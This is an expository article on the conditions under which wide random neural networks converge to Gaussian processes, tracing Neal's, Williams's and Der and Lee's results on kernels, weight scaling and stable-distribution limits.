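# When wide random neural networks become Gaussian processes: the conditions on weights, biases and activation functions

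## Random networks, Gaussian processes and the scaling of weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights and biases. Choosing these constants at random makes the function random. In 1994, Radford Neal showed that the random function of a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. Gaussian processes are among the easiest random functions to work with, since a mean and a covariance describe them completely. Later work extended the result to deep networks and to many distributions of weights. But for some choices of weights, biases and activation function, the wide network approaches a different kind of random function or a constant, or does not converge.

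### The network, layer by layer

In a fully connected network the units sit in layers, and each unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. Suppose the preceding layer passes on n numbers h_1, …, h_n. Unit i then computes

z_i = b_i + W_i1 h_1 + W_i2 h_2 + … + W_in h_n

and passes on σ(z_i). Here W_ij is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, b_i is the bias of unit i, the sum z_i is its pre-activation, and σ is the activation function, the same for every unit. Two common choices of σ are tanh, which squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. If σ were linear, all the layers together would amount to a single linear map.

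For the first hidden layer, the numbers h_j are simply the n_0 coordinates of the input x. After that come the remaining hidden layers, L in all, with widths n_1 to n_L. The pre-activations of one last layer are the network's output, with no activation function on top. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, sets the network up in this way and calls L its depth. A network with ten input coordinates, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output has 11,000 weights and 1,001 biases. In the infinite-width limit the hidden widths grow without bound while the input dimension, the output dimension and the depth stay put. (Names vary in the literature. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, use "activation" for what most others call the pre-activation.)

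All weights and biases are independent with mean zero. A weight into a unit with n incoming connections has variance C_W/n, and a bias has variance C_b. Hanin writes each weight as √(C_W/n) times a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, which separates the size of the weights from the shape of their distribution. The distribution may be normal but need not be. Huang and Deng (2026), in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the same variances, with normal weights, as the standard choice and write σ_w² for C_W and σ_b² for C_b. Much of the theory depends on the weight variance having a factor of 1/n while the bias variance does not.

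### Two reasons to draw the parameters at random

One reason to study random networks comes from Bayesian statistics. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argues that a network with only a few hidden units is rarely a believable model, because few real relationships are a sum of, say, three tanh functions. A network with many hidden units can approximate any function arbitrarily closely, but fitting it by maximum likelihood leads to drastic overfitting. The Bayesian alternative is to put a probability distribution, the prior, on the parameters. Bayes' rule then uses the training data to turn the prior into a posterior distribution (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026, *Lecture notes*), and predictions are averaged over the posterior.

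A prior on weights is difficult to choose directly because people have opinions about functions, such as how smooth they are or how far they swing, but not about the weight between unit 17 and unit 230. A statistician therefore needs to know what distribution over functions a given prior on weights implies. In Neal's example, which uses networks with 1,000 hidden units and normal weights, raising the standard deviation of the input weights from 1 to 5 makes the functions visibly wigglier. For large networks, one cannot see such effects just by inspecting the prior, but a limit theorem helps to work them out.

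The other reason is that ordinary training starts from a random network. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error on the training data. If all the units in a layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical adjustments and remain copies of each other, so practitioners begin from a random draw, called the initialisation. As Hanin points out, random networks are therefore the initial conditions of nearly every training run. Both uses start from the same mathematical object, a distribution on parameters that the network's formula turns into a distribution on functions, but they differ in what happens after the draw.

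### Gaussian processes and kernels

Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. Here the random variables are the values f(x) of a random function, one for each input x. A mean function and a covariance function fix the whole process. With weights and biases of mean zero the mean function is zero, which leaves only the covariance, or kernel:

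K(x, x') = E[f(x) f(x')]

For a Gaussian process f with mean 0 and the common kernel K(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2), the values f(0) and f(1) each have variance 1. Their covariance is exp(−1/2), about 0.61, so they tend to go up and down together. If we observe f(0) = 2, f(1) is still normally distributed, but its mean moves from 0 to 1.21 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.63. The covariance between f(0) and f(3) is only 0.011, so observing f(0) barely changes the prediction for f(3). The kernel determines how an observation at one input changes the prediction at another, which is why Bayesian prediction with a zero-mean Gaussian process requires only the kernel, the data and the noise level.

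The function values of a Gaussian process must be jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than each value being normal. In his lecture *Gaussian Processes* (2023), Rasmussen warns against simply giving each function value its own mean and variance. To see how this can fail, let f(0) be a standard normal variable, and let f(1) equal f(0) or −f(0), according to the toss of a fair coin. Each value is normal and their covariance is zero, but they are strongly dependent. Their sum is exactly zero half of the time, which is impossible for a jointly normal pair with these variances and zero covariance. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, and proofs about wide networks use this fact repeatedly.

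The first layer of a random network already gives a Gaussian process, provided its weights and biases are normal. Each pre-activation there is a linear function of x with normal coefficients, and its kernel is

K(x, x') = C_b + C_W (x · x')/n_0

where x · x' is the dot product. With a one-dimensional input and C_b = C_W = 1 this is a random straight line. At the inputs 1 and 2 its values have variances 2 and 5 and covariance 3. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, stress that this holds exactly, at every width. Then the activation function destroys the normality. What brings it back, and only in the limit, is the summation over many units in the next layer.

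### Two limit theorems

Two classical theorems do the work. The central limit theorem concerns sums. Let X_1, …, X_n be independent random vectors with the same distribution, mean zero and a finite covariance matrix Σ. As n grows, the distribution of

(X_1 + … + X_n)/√n

approaches the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The theorem has to cover vectors because a hidden unit contributes one number for each input under study, and those numbers depend on each other. The distribution of the individual X_j leaves no trace in the limit except through Σ. If the variance is infinite, the theorem does not apply.

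Let Y_1, …, Y_n be independent with the same distribution and a finite mean μ. By the law of large numbers, their average (Y_1 + … + Y_n)/n approaches μ as n grows, meaning that the probability that it differs from μ by more than any fixed positive margin tends to zero. If each Y_j has variance v, the average has variance v/n.

Deep networks need a version that tolerates some dependence, since the units of a deep layer all depend on the same random layers below. Suppose any two different terms have covariance c. The variance of the average is then

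v/n + (1 − 1/n) c

and it still tends to zero if c tends to zero as the network widens and v stays bounded. Hanin's proof for deep networks uses this formula.

The two theorems have different jobs in a network. Freeze a hidden layer, so that its outputs h_j(x) are known numbers, and draw only the weights and the bias of the next unit. The covariance of that unit's pre-activation at x and x' is

C_b + (C_W/n) [h_1(x) h_1(x') + … + h_n(x) h_n(x')]

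The expression in brackets, divided by n, is an average over hidden units. It varies between draws of the hidden layer, but by the law of large numbers it varies less and less as n grows, so the limit has a single fixed kernel. The limiting distribution is normal because of the central limit theorem.

### Why the weight variance goes as 1/n

Where does the factor 1/n come from? Leave the bias aside and look at the sum

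S = w_1 h_1 + … + w_n h_n

Let the weights be independent of each other and of the h_j, with mean zero and variance C_W n^(−a) for some exponent a, and let q be the mean square of each h_j. Squaring S gives n terms of the form w_j² h_j² and many cross terms w_j w_k h_j h_k. Every cross term has mean zero, because w_j and w_k are independent with mean zero. This is true even if the h_j depend on each other. What remains is

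Var(S) = n · C_W n^(−a) · q = C_W q n^(1−a)

So everything depends on the sign of 1 − a. Setting C_W q = 1 gives these values:

| Exponent a | Variance of S at n = 100 | Variance of S at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

As the width n grows, the variance grows without bound if a < 1, shrinks to zero if a > 1, and stays constant if a = 1. Weights of size 1/√n, rather than 1/n, are small enough because the n terms in the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √n. With a = 1 and C_W = 1, a typical weight is about 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Neal concludes that no hidden unit in such a network is individually important.

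When the variance explodes, the network has no limiting function. The explosion is harder to see in a hidden layer with tanh, because tanh of a huge number is very nearly 1 or −1, so the unit acts like a switch. When the variance vanishes, the network's output shrinks to its bias, so the random function becomes a random constant.

The argument does not apply to the first layer, where the number of incoming connections is the input dimension n_0, which does not grow. Dividing by n_0 in that layer is a convention, which Matthews and colleagues do not follow.

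The scaling a = 1 is not right for every purpose. *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (Yu and Spiliopoulos, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer of N units whose output is multiplied by N^(−γ), with γ between 1/2 and 1. At initialization, this is equivalent to a = 2γ. As N grows, the untrained network's output tends to a normal random variable if γ = 1/2 and to zero if γ is larger. Multiplying the output by N^(γ−1/2) recovers the same normal variable, so a larger γ changes only the size of the output. Yet when Yu and Spiliopoulos trained such networks on two standard sets of images, accuracy on both training and test data rose steadily as γ went from 1/2 towards 1. Huang and Deng describe γ = 1, with a suitably rescaled learning rate, as a regime in which the hidden units change substantially during training.

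*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) counts a scaling as stable only if, at initialization, the hidden pre-activations neither explode nor vanish and the output does not explode. The output is allowed to vanish because it can still grow during training, but a hidden layer whose pre-activations have all vanished passes on almost no information about the input.

### Why a bias is different

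A unit sums n weighted terms and one bias. Because the weighted terms are many and each is small, the central limit theorem makes their sum approach a Gaussian as n grows, even if the weights are not Gaussian. The bias is a single term that is not scaled down with n, so it keeps its original distribution.

Suppose the bias of the output unit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the weighted sum has variance 1/4. At large width, the distribution of the output at any one input has two humps, centred on 1 and −1, each approximately normal with standard deviation 1/2. Widening the network from 100 units to 10,000 brings each hump closer to normal but does not merge them. Hanin therefore takes the biases to be normal. The alternative is to let their variance shrink to zero along with that of the weights.

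The bias is the same for every input, so it shifts the whole function up or down and adds the constant C_b to the kernel at every pair of inputs.

### Convergence at finitely many inputs

Convergence of a random function to a Gaussian process is usually defined using finite lists of inputs. The random network's values at the inputs x_1, …, x_k form a vector. The network converges at finitely many inputs if, for every such list, the distribution of this vector approaches the joint normal distribution with covariances K(x_i, x_j) as the width grows and the list stays fixed.

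For a network with one hidden layer, Matthews and colleagues give the argument for two inputs, x and x'. They stack the outputs at x and x' into one vector. This vector is a bias term plus a sum of independent vectors, one per hidden unit, so the central limit theorem applies. The same argument works for more inputs, with a longer vector. The normal distributions for different lists of inputs agree wherever the lists overlap, so by a theorem of Kolmogorov, together they define a random function.

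Convergence on finite lists of inputs is enough for many purposes, since a prediction task involves only finitely many training and test inputs. But some properties of a function, such as its maximum or its continuity, depend on infinitely many inputs, and for these properties convergence on finite lists can be very misleading. Consider a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 2/n, at a location chosen uniformly at random. For any five inputs, the chance that the spike touches one of them is at most 10/n, or one in a thousand at n = 10,000. The function therefore converges to zero on every finite list, even though its maximum is 1 for every n (or very nearly 1, if the spike sits at an edge).

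Excluding such behaviour requires a further property, tightness. Hanin proves it for random networks by showing that, on any bounded region of inputs and with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the size and steepness of the network's output stay below a constant that does not depend on the widths. The spike has no such bound because its sides get steeper as n grows. Together with convergence on finite lists, tightness gives convergence of the network as a random continuous function, and *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) states the Gaussian limit in this stronger sense. Convergence on finite lists alone also does not establish how wide a network must be for a good approximation. Wiederhold and colleagues point out that the error bounds for a fixed list contain constants that grow with the number of inputs, so a width that guarantees a good approximation at ten inputs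 may not guarantee one at ten thousand.

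## 1994 to 1998: one wide hidden layer

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, argued that a Bayesian does not need to limit the number of hidden units to avoid overfitting a small data set, provided that the prior over functions approaches a reasonable limit as that number grows. He first released the work as a technical report in 1994, and a very similar text is chapter 2 of his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. In the thesis he also got good results on small data sets using large networks with priors of this kind.

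### Neal's argument

Consider a network with n hidden units and one output,

f(x) = b + v_1 h_1(x) + … + v_n h_n(x)

where b is the output bias, v_j is the weight from hidden unit j to the output, and h_j(x) is what that unit passes on. In the usual case h_j(x) = σ(a_j + u_j · x), with a hidden bias a_j and a vector u_j of hidden weights.

The pair (a_j, u_j) has the same distribution for every hidden unit and is independent across units. For any inputs x_1, …, x_k, the vectors (h_j(x_1), …, h_j(x_k)) are therefore independent and identically distributed across hidden units. The entries within each vector depend on each other because they share a_j and u_j.

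The output weights have mean zero and variance C_W/n, and they are independent of each other and of the hidden layer. So the contribution v_j h_j(x) has mean zero even if h_j(x) does not (a ReLU unit, for example, never has a negative output). The covariance of this contribution between two inputs is

E[v_j²] E[h_j(x) h_j(x')] = (C_W/n) E[h(x) h(x')]

where h stands for any one hidden unit. There are n such contributions, no two of them are correlated, and the bias adds C_b. Hence

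K(x, x') = C_b + C_W E[h(x) h(x')]

This calculation gives the same kernel for any number of hidden units, without taking a limit. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) states this explicitly for the error function activation. Width affects only the shape of the distribution.

Neal applies the central limit theorem to the vector of outputs at x_1, …, x_k. The sum over hidden units becomes jointly normal as n grows, and adding a normal bias keeps it jointly normal. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process with kernel K.

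A small example shows how the distribution of the output changes as the hidden layer widens. The network has n hidden units that each output 1 or −1, output weights that are each 1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, and no bias. With four hidden units, the output at any one input is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and it is 0 with probability 6/16. With 10,000 hidden units, the possible outputs are 0.02 apart and their probabilities closely follow a normal curve. The variance is 1 in both networks.

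### What the theorem needs and what it leaves free

| Part of the network | Required | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | Independent of each other and of the hidden layer; mean 0; one fixed distribution with finite variance, scaled by 1/√n | The shape of that distribution |
| Output bias | Normal with mean 0, or absent; independent of everything else | Its variance C_b |
| Hidden weights and biases | The same joint distribution for every unit; units independent of each other | The distribution itself, including its mean, its variance and any dependence within a unit |
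| Activation function | E[h(x)²] finite at every input x | Its form, which may have jumps and need not be bounded |

Giving the output weights variance C_W/n does not by itself guarantee a Gaussian limit. Suppose each weight is zero with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise √C_W or −√C_W with equal probability. The variance is C_W/n, but on average only one hidden unit is connected to the output. Even in a very wide network, there is a probability of about 0.37 that no unit is connected and the output is just the bias. Drawing the weights from one fixed distribution and scaling them by 1/√n excludes this case.

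The output weights need not all have the same distribution, however. *Beyond Gaussian Processes* (Der and Lee, 2005) proved the Gaussian limit for bounded hidden units and independent output weights that satisfy Lindeberg's condition, which prevents any single weight from dominating the sum. Weights that share a common bound before scaling satisfy this condition if their total variance grows without limit.

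Early versions of the theorem assumed a bounded activation function, which allows tanh but not ReLU. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) replaces boundedness with the finite second moment in the table. Its theorem requires only that the parameters be independent and centred with finite variances. This is too weak for the output bias, because a bias of ±1 gives the output's distribution two peaks at any width. The hidden weights don't need finite variance as long as E[h(x)²] is finite. A tanh network can therefore have Cauchy-distributed hidden weights, whose variance is infinite, because tanh is bounded. In a ReLU network, these weights make E[h(x)²] infinite, so the theorem no longer applies.

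The second moment E[h(x)²] can also be finite at some inputs and infinite at others. For example, with the activation σ(z) = exp(z²), one input, and normal hidden weights and biases of variance 0.1, the pre-activation has variance 0.1(1 + x²). The second moment is finite only when this variance is below 1/4, so the Gaussian limit holds only for |x| below about 1.22.

The hidden weights can have any distribution, but the choice affects the kernel. Hanin explains that a first-layer pre-activation is a sum over a fixed number of input coordinates, so the central limit theorem does not make it Gaussian. For example, suppose the network has no biases and its activation is the error function, which is S-shaped like tanh. If the hidden weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability, E[h(1)²] is 0.710. If it is standard normal, with the same mean and variance, E[h(1)²] is 0.465. The output weights, by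 contrast, affect the kernel only through their variance.

The units are no longer independent when the variances are random. This is common in Bayesian practice because the right value of C_W is rarely known. In *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), Williams considered a single random variance shared by all the output weights. A large value makes every unit's contribution large at once, so the central limit theorem does not apply. The limit is still Gaussian for each fixed variance, but when the variance is random, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes, with a kernel that depends on the variance drawn.

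### Rough functions and smooth ones

The theorem covers hidden layers that produce very different functions. Neal found that the limit can be smooth, Brownian or fractional Brownian, depending on the activation function and the prior on the hidden weights. To see how, consider the change in f between two nearby inputs. The output bias cancels, and

E[(f(x) − f(x'))²] = C_W E[(h(x) − h(x'))²]

The question is therefore how fast the right-hand side shrinks as the distance s between x and x' goes to zero.

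Start with step units on a one-dimensional input: h(x) is the sign of a + ux, so each unit switches once, at the point −a/u. The difference h(x) − h(x') is 2 or −2 if the switching point lies between the two inputs and zero otherwise. With a and u standard normal, the switching points have density 1/(π(1 + x²)), which gives

E[(f(x) − f(x'))²] ≈ 4 C_W s / (π(1 + x²))

The variance of the change is proportional to the distance, as it is for Brownian motion, the continuous but nowhere differentiable path of a randomly jostled particle. Changes over separate intervals are also independent, as in Brownian motion. They are uncorrelated because a unit that switches in one interval cannot switch in another, and uncorrelated changes that are jointly normal are independent. At finite width the function is a staircase with n steps of random sign, like a random walk.

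The function resembles Brownian motion only locally, because few hidden units switch far from the origin. Over the same small step in x, the variance of the function's change is a tenth as large at x = 3 as at x = 0. Der and Lee note that the function becomes constant as |x| grows.

A tanh unit with normally distributed hidden weights is differentiable everywhere. When x and x' are a small distance s apart, h(x) − h(x') is approximately s times the derivative, so the variance of this difference is proportional to s² and the limiting function is smooth.

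In fractional Brownian motion, the variance of the change between two inputs a distance s apart is proportional to s^η for some η between 0 and 2, with η = 1 giving ordinary Brownian motion. Tanh units can produce values of η between 1 and 2 if each unit has its own random scale S, which multiplies both its bias a and its weight u. The scale leaves the switching point −a/u unchanged, but a larger S makes the transition sharper. The unit looks like a step at distances much larger than 1/S and smooth at much smaller ones. Averaged over switching points, a unit with a large S contributes roughly s²S to the squared change if S is below 1/s, and roughly s if S is above it. If the scales have a heavy tail, so that the probability that S exceeds t falls like t^(−β) with β between 0 and 1, both kinds of unit contribute an amount proportional to s^(1+β), so η = 1 + β.

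| Hidden layer | Variance of a small change | Typical change shrinks, for inputs ten times closer, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Step units | proportional to s | 3.2 |
| tanh, heavy-tailed scales with β = 1/2 | proportional to s^1.5 | 5.6 |
| tanh, normal hidden weights | proportional to s² | 10 |

When β is below 1, the scale S has no finite mean, but the Gaussian limit still holds because tanh is bounded and each unit's scale is drawn separately. If the whole layer shared one scale, the kernel would be random, as in Williams's example.

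Many modern activation functions lie between a step and a smooth curve. In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) derive the smoothness of the limit for activation functions that are irregular only at zero, with normal parameters and inputs on a sphere. Smoothness here is the number of derivatives the limit has, which can be a fraction. For one hidden layer of step units it is just under 1/2, the same as for Brownian motion, and for ReLU it is one higher. In one dimension, this is because the derivative of ReLU is a step, so the derivative of a ReLU network is a network of step units, and the limit is as smooth as a path whose slope follows Brownian motion. The roughness of the step-unit limit also appears in the set of inputs where the function crosses a given level, which is fractal according to *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

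Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that a network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function of degree m can represent only polynomials of degree at most m, however wide it is. If σ(z) = z², for example, a network with one input is a quadratic a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x² at every width. As the width grows, the three coefficients approach a joint normal distribution, so the limit is a Gaussian process, but every function drawn from it is still a quadratic.

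### What disappears in the limit

Neal saw a drawback in his Gaussian limit. One attraction of neural networks is that a hidden unit might come to represent a feature of the data that matters by itself. Neal objected that with a Gaussian prior on the output weights, every unit's contribution becomes negligible, so none can represent such a feature. In a network with 10,000 hidden units and C_W = 1, the largest output weight is typically about four standard deviations from zero, or 0.04. Removing that unit from a tanh network changes the output by at most 0.04 at any input. To avoid this, Neal drew the output weights from stable distributions with infinite variance, under which a few units keep large weights at any width.

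The outputs of a network with several outputs share the hidden layer, but each has its own output weights and bias. Neal states on page 38 of his thesis that two such outputs are independent because the weights leading into them are independent. Hanin points out in a footnote that this is wrong at finite width.

A network with one ReLU unit, two outputs and no biases shows why it is a mistake to treat the outputs as independent. If the unit's pre-activation is standard normal, its activation is zero half the time, which makes both outputs zero. If the outputs were independent, both would be zero only a quarter of the time.

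With more hidden units the dependence is weaker but still there. The two outputs f_1(x) and f_2(x) have zero covariance at every width, so one has to look at their squares. Given the hidden layer, both outputs have the same variance

(C_W/n) [h_1(x)² + … + h_n(x)²]

When this is large, both outputs tend to be far from zero. The covariance of f_1(x)² and f_2(x)² equals the variance of this expression, which is C_W² Var(h(x)²)/n. For ReLU units with standard normal pre-activations, normal output weights and C_W = 2, the correlation between the two squares is 5/(2n + 15), which gives 0.29 for one hidden unit, 0.14 for ten and 0.0025 for a thousand.

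Neal was right that the two outputs are independent in the limit, but his reason was wrong. A correct argument applies the central limit theorem to the vector of both outputs. This shows that they are jointly normal in the limit, so zero covariance implies independence. Hanin instead starts by holding the hidden layer fixed, an approach that also works for deep networks.

Der and Lee recall that this independence was among the early reservations about replacing networks with Gaussian processes. Suppose a network predicts a patient's blood pressure and heart rate from the same measurements. In a finite network, data on heart rate change the posterior distribution of the hidden units and so affect the predictions for blood pressure. In the infinite network, heart rate data have no effect on the blood pressure predictions if the measurement noise is also independent.

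### Williams's kernels

Neal's theorem expresses the kernel as an expectation. Williams regarded the theorem as an existence proof, because making predictions requires evaluating that expectation. He found closed-form formulas for it for two kinds of hidden unit.

One uses the error function,

erf(z) = (2/√π) ∫_0^z exp(−t²) dt

which rises from −1 to 1 and, suitably scaled, looks very much like tanh. Let the hidden weights and biases be normal with mean zero, and write k(x, x') for the covariance of a hidden unit's pre-activations at x and x'. Williams's result is

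E[h(x) h(x')] = (2/π) arcsin( 2k(x, x') / √((1 + 2k(x, x))(1 + 2k(x', x'))) )

Williams obtained it by differentiating the integral with respect to an auxiliary parameter. It also has a short probabilistic derivation. The value erf(z) is the average sign of z + ξ, where ξ is normal with mean zero and variance 1/2. For two jointly normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ. Adding independent copies of ξ to the two pre-activations raises each variance by 1/2 without changing the covariance, so their correlation becomes the fraction in the formula.

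For a scalar input with hidden weights and biases of variance 1, k(x, x') = 1 + xx'. Taking C_W = 1 and no output bias, the inputs 0 and 1 give:

| Pair of inputs | k(x, x') | Argument of arcsin | K(x, x') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.465 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 4/5 | 0.590 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2/√15 ≈ 0.516 | 0.345 |

The correlation between f(0) and f(1) is thus 0.66. Observing f(0) = 1 raises the expected value of f(1) from 0 to 0.74 and reduces its variance from 0.590 to 0.333. An output bias of variance 1 would add 1 to every entry in the last column and raise the correlation to 0.88.

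The same formulas quantify how rough f is with step units. Between the inputs 0 and 0.1, the change in f has variance 0.127 with step units and 0.0057 with erf units. Between 0 and 0.01, the variance is 0.0127 with step units and 0.000057 with erf units.

This kernel depends on where the inputs lie as well as on their difference, unlike many kernels in common use. For inputs far from the origin, E[h(x)h(x')] is approximately 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between x and x'. If two such inputs lie in opposite directions, the hidden-unit values at them are almost perfectly anticorrelated, because most units are near 1 at one input and near −1 at the other. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, plot functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel. The functions vary faster as the hidden-weight variance grows, and they flatten out far from zero.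 Rasmussen and Williams also warn about the similar-looking "sigmoid kernel" tanh(a + b x · x'), which is not a valid covariance function and so cannot be the kernel of any random network.

Williams's other kernel is for units that respond only near a centre u, with h(x) = exp(−|x − u|²/(2σ_g²)). Such a unit does not apply an activation function to a weighted sum, but Neal's argument never used that form. With normally distributed centres of variance σ_u² in each direction, the expectation E[h(x)h(x')] is a constant times

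exp(−|x|²/(2σ_m²)) exp(−|x − x'|²/(2σ_s²)) exp(−|x'|²/(2σ_m²))

where σ_m² = 2σ_u² + σ_g² and σ_s² = 2σ_g² + σ_g⁴/σ_u². The middle factor is the familiar squared exponential kernel, and the outer factors damp it away from the origin, where there are few centres. With one input and σ_g = σ_u = 1, E[h(x)²] is 0.577 at x = 0 and only 0.029 at x = 3. Spreading the centres ever more widely removes the damping, but C_W must then grow without bound to compensate, and Williams notes that the central limit theorem would no longer hold.

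### Why infinite networks were easier to compute with

With a formula for K, Bayesian prediction becomes matrix algebra. Suppose there are m training examples whose targets t equal the function's values plus independent normal noise of variance τ². Let K_m be the m × m matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k_* the vector of kernel values between a new input x_* and the training inputs. The prediction at x_* is normal with

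mean = k_*ᵀ (K_m + τ²I)⁻¹ t

variance = K(x_*, x_*) − k_*ᵀ (K_m + τ²I)⁻¹ k_*

The computation grows as m³ and does not depend on the number of hidden units. For a finite network, the posterior distribution of the weights has no such formula. The only alternative Williams knew of was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a random walk through the space of weights and averages the predictions along the way. It is slow for a large network, and it can be hard to tell whether the chain has run for long enough. A network with one input and 1,000 hidden units has 3,001 weights and biases to explore. With an infinite network, the chain has to explore only the prior variances, and only if they are unknown. Williams (1998), in *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks*, therefore described Bayesian prediction as easier, "somewhat paradoxically", with infinite networks than with finite ones.

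The advantage depended on the size of the data set. Doubling the number of cases, m, multiplies the computation by eight. In *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, Neal (1998) put the practical limit at about a thousand cases.

Williams also tested how large a finite network had to be to predict about as well as the infinite one. He drew data from the Gaussian process for erf units with a single input, and ran Neal's Monte Carlo program on finite networks with matching priors. The networks needed on the order of hundreds of hidden units, although ten seemed to be enough for some of the functions he drew. He expected this number to depend on the prior variances, but tested only one setting, with a standard deviation of 10 for the hidden weights and 2 for the hidden biases.

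## 1994 to 2006 and after: infinite variance and dominating weights

The Gaussian limit for one hidden layer depends on the central limit theorem. The limit can fail if the output weights have infinite variance, or if their variances are so unequal that a few weights dominate the sum at any width. Neal (1994) chose infinite variance to keep individual hidden units important at any width.

### Stable distributions and the factor n^(1/α)

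The characteristic function of a random variable X is E[exp(itX)], taken as a function of the real number t. It determines the distribution of X, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. A symmetric stable distribution with index α and scale λ has the characteristic function

E[exp(itX)] = exp(−|λt|^α)

with α above 0 and at most 2. For α = 2 this is the normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2λ², and for α = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution. When α is below 2, the probability that |X| exceeds a large number t falls like t^(−α), and E|X|^p is finite only for p below α. The variance is therefore infinite, and for α ≤ 1 there isn't even a mean.

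The sum of n independent copies of X has the characteristic function

exp(−n|λt|^α) = exp(−|n^(1/α) λt|^α)

so it has the same distribution as n^(1/α) X. To keep the sum from growing, one has to divide it by n^(1/α). This is √n in the normal case and n in the Cauchy case. The average of 10,000 Cauchy variables has exactly the distribution of a single one, and dividing their sum by √n would leave it 100 times too large.

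The same factor works for weights that merely have power-law tails. Suppose a weight v is symmetric and exceeds t in size with probability t^(−α), for every t ≥ 1. Among n such weights, the expected number larger than t in size is n t^(−α), which equals 1 at t = n^(1/α), so the largest weight is about as large as the whole sum. Once the weights are divided by n^(1/α), the expected number larger than u in size is u^(−α), whatever the width. With α = 1, about ten weights exceed 0.1 in size whether the network has a thousand hidden units or a million. In the limit, as Neal noted in his 2022 talk, the weights form a Poisson process, meaning that the numbers of weights in separate size ranges are independent Poisson variables.

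The median size of the largest scaled output weight shows the contrast with normal weights:

| Width n | Standard normal weights, divided by √n | Standard Cauchy weights, divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0050 | 0.92 |

### The limiting process

Neal showed that with stable output weights the output at any single input has a stable distribution. For several inputs together he had only empirical evidence. Der and Lee supplied the proof in 2005, for a network

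f_n(x) = n^(−1/α) [v_1 h_1(x) + … + v_n h_n(x)]

with bounded hidden units, independent and identically distributed, and independent stable output weights of index α and scale λ. As n grows, f_n converges at finitely many inputs to a process f with the joint characteristic function

E[exp(i(t_1 f(x_1) + … + t_k f(x_k)))] = exp(−λ^α E|t_1 h(x_1) + … + t_k h(x_k)|^α)

To see where this comes from, freeze the hidden layer and write g_j for t_1 h_j(x_1) + … + t_k h_j(x_k). The combination t_1 f_n(x_1) + … + t_k f_n(x_k) is then a weighted sum of stable variables, with characteristic function

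exp(−λ^α (|g_1|^α + … + |g_n|^α)/n)

By the law of large numbers, the average in the exponent approaches E|g|^α.

For α = 2 the exponent is quadratic in the t's, and the formula reduces to Neal's Gaussian process with C_W = 2λ². For smaller α the covariance of f(x) and f(x') does not exist, so there is no kernel. Its replacement is a measure on the unit sphere in k dimensions, which specifies the directions in which the vector (f(x_1), …, f(x_k)) takes its extreme values. These are the directions of the vectors (h(x_1), …, h(x_k)), because one hidden unit with a huge output weight moves all k outputs along its own vector. Such a measure can describe far more kinds of dependence than a k × k covariance matrix can.

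Der and Lee proved the same limit for any weights whose density has tails proportional to |v|^(−α−1) with α below 2, such as Student t weights with α degrees of freedom. The limit depends on the weight distribution only through α and the heaviness of its tails, much as the Gaussian limit depends only on the variance.

### Lévy motion in place of Brownian motion

With step units and normal output weights, the limiting function looks locally like Brownian motion. Der and Lee worked out what happens when the output weights are stable instead. Take two nearby inputs x and y, and let p be the probability that a given unit switches between them. Then h(x) − h(y) is 2 or −2 with total probability p and zero otherwise, so

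E|h(x) − h(y)|^α = 2^α p

The change f(x) − f(y) therefore has a stable distribution with scale 2λ p^(1/α). Since p is roughly proportional to the distance between the inputs, this scale grows like the distance to the power 1/α.

Changes over separate intervals are independent. Each unit switches at most once, so at most one of its changes is nonzero. If the intervals have switching probabilities p_1, p_2, …, the exponent of the joint characteristic function is therefore −(2λ)^α (p_1|t_1|^α + p_2|t_2|^α + …), and the function factorises. This replaces the zero-covariance argument used for Brownian motion, which is not available here. A process with independent, stable changes of this size is a stable Lévy motion.

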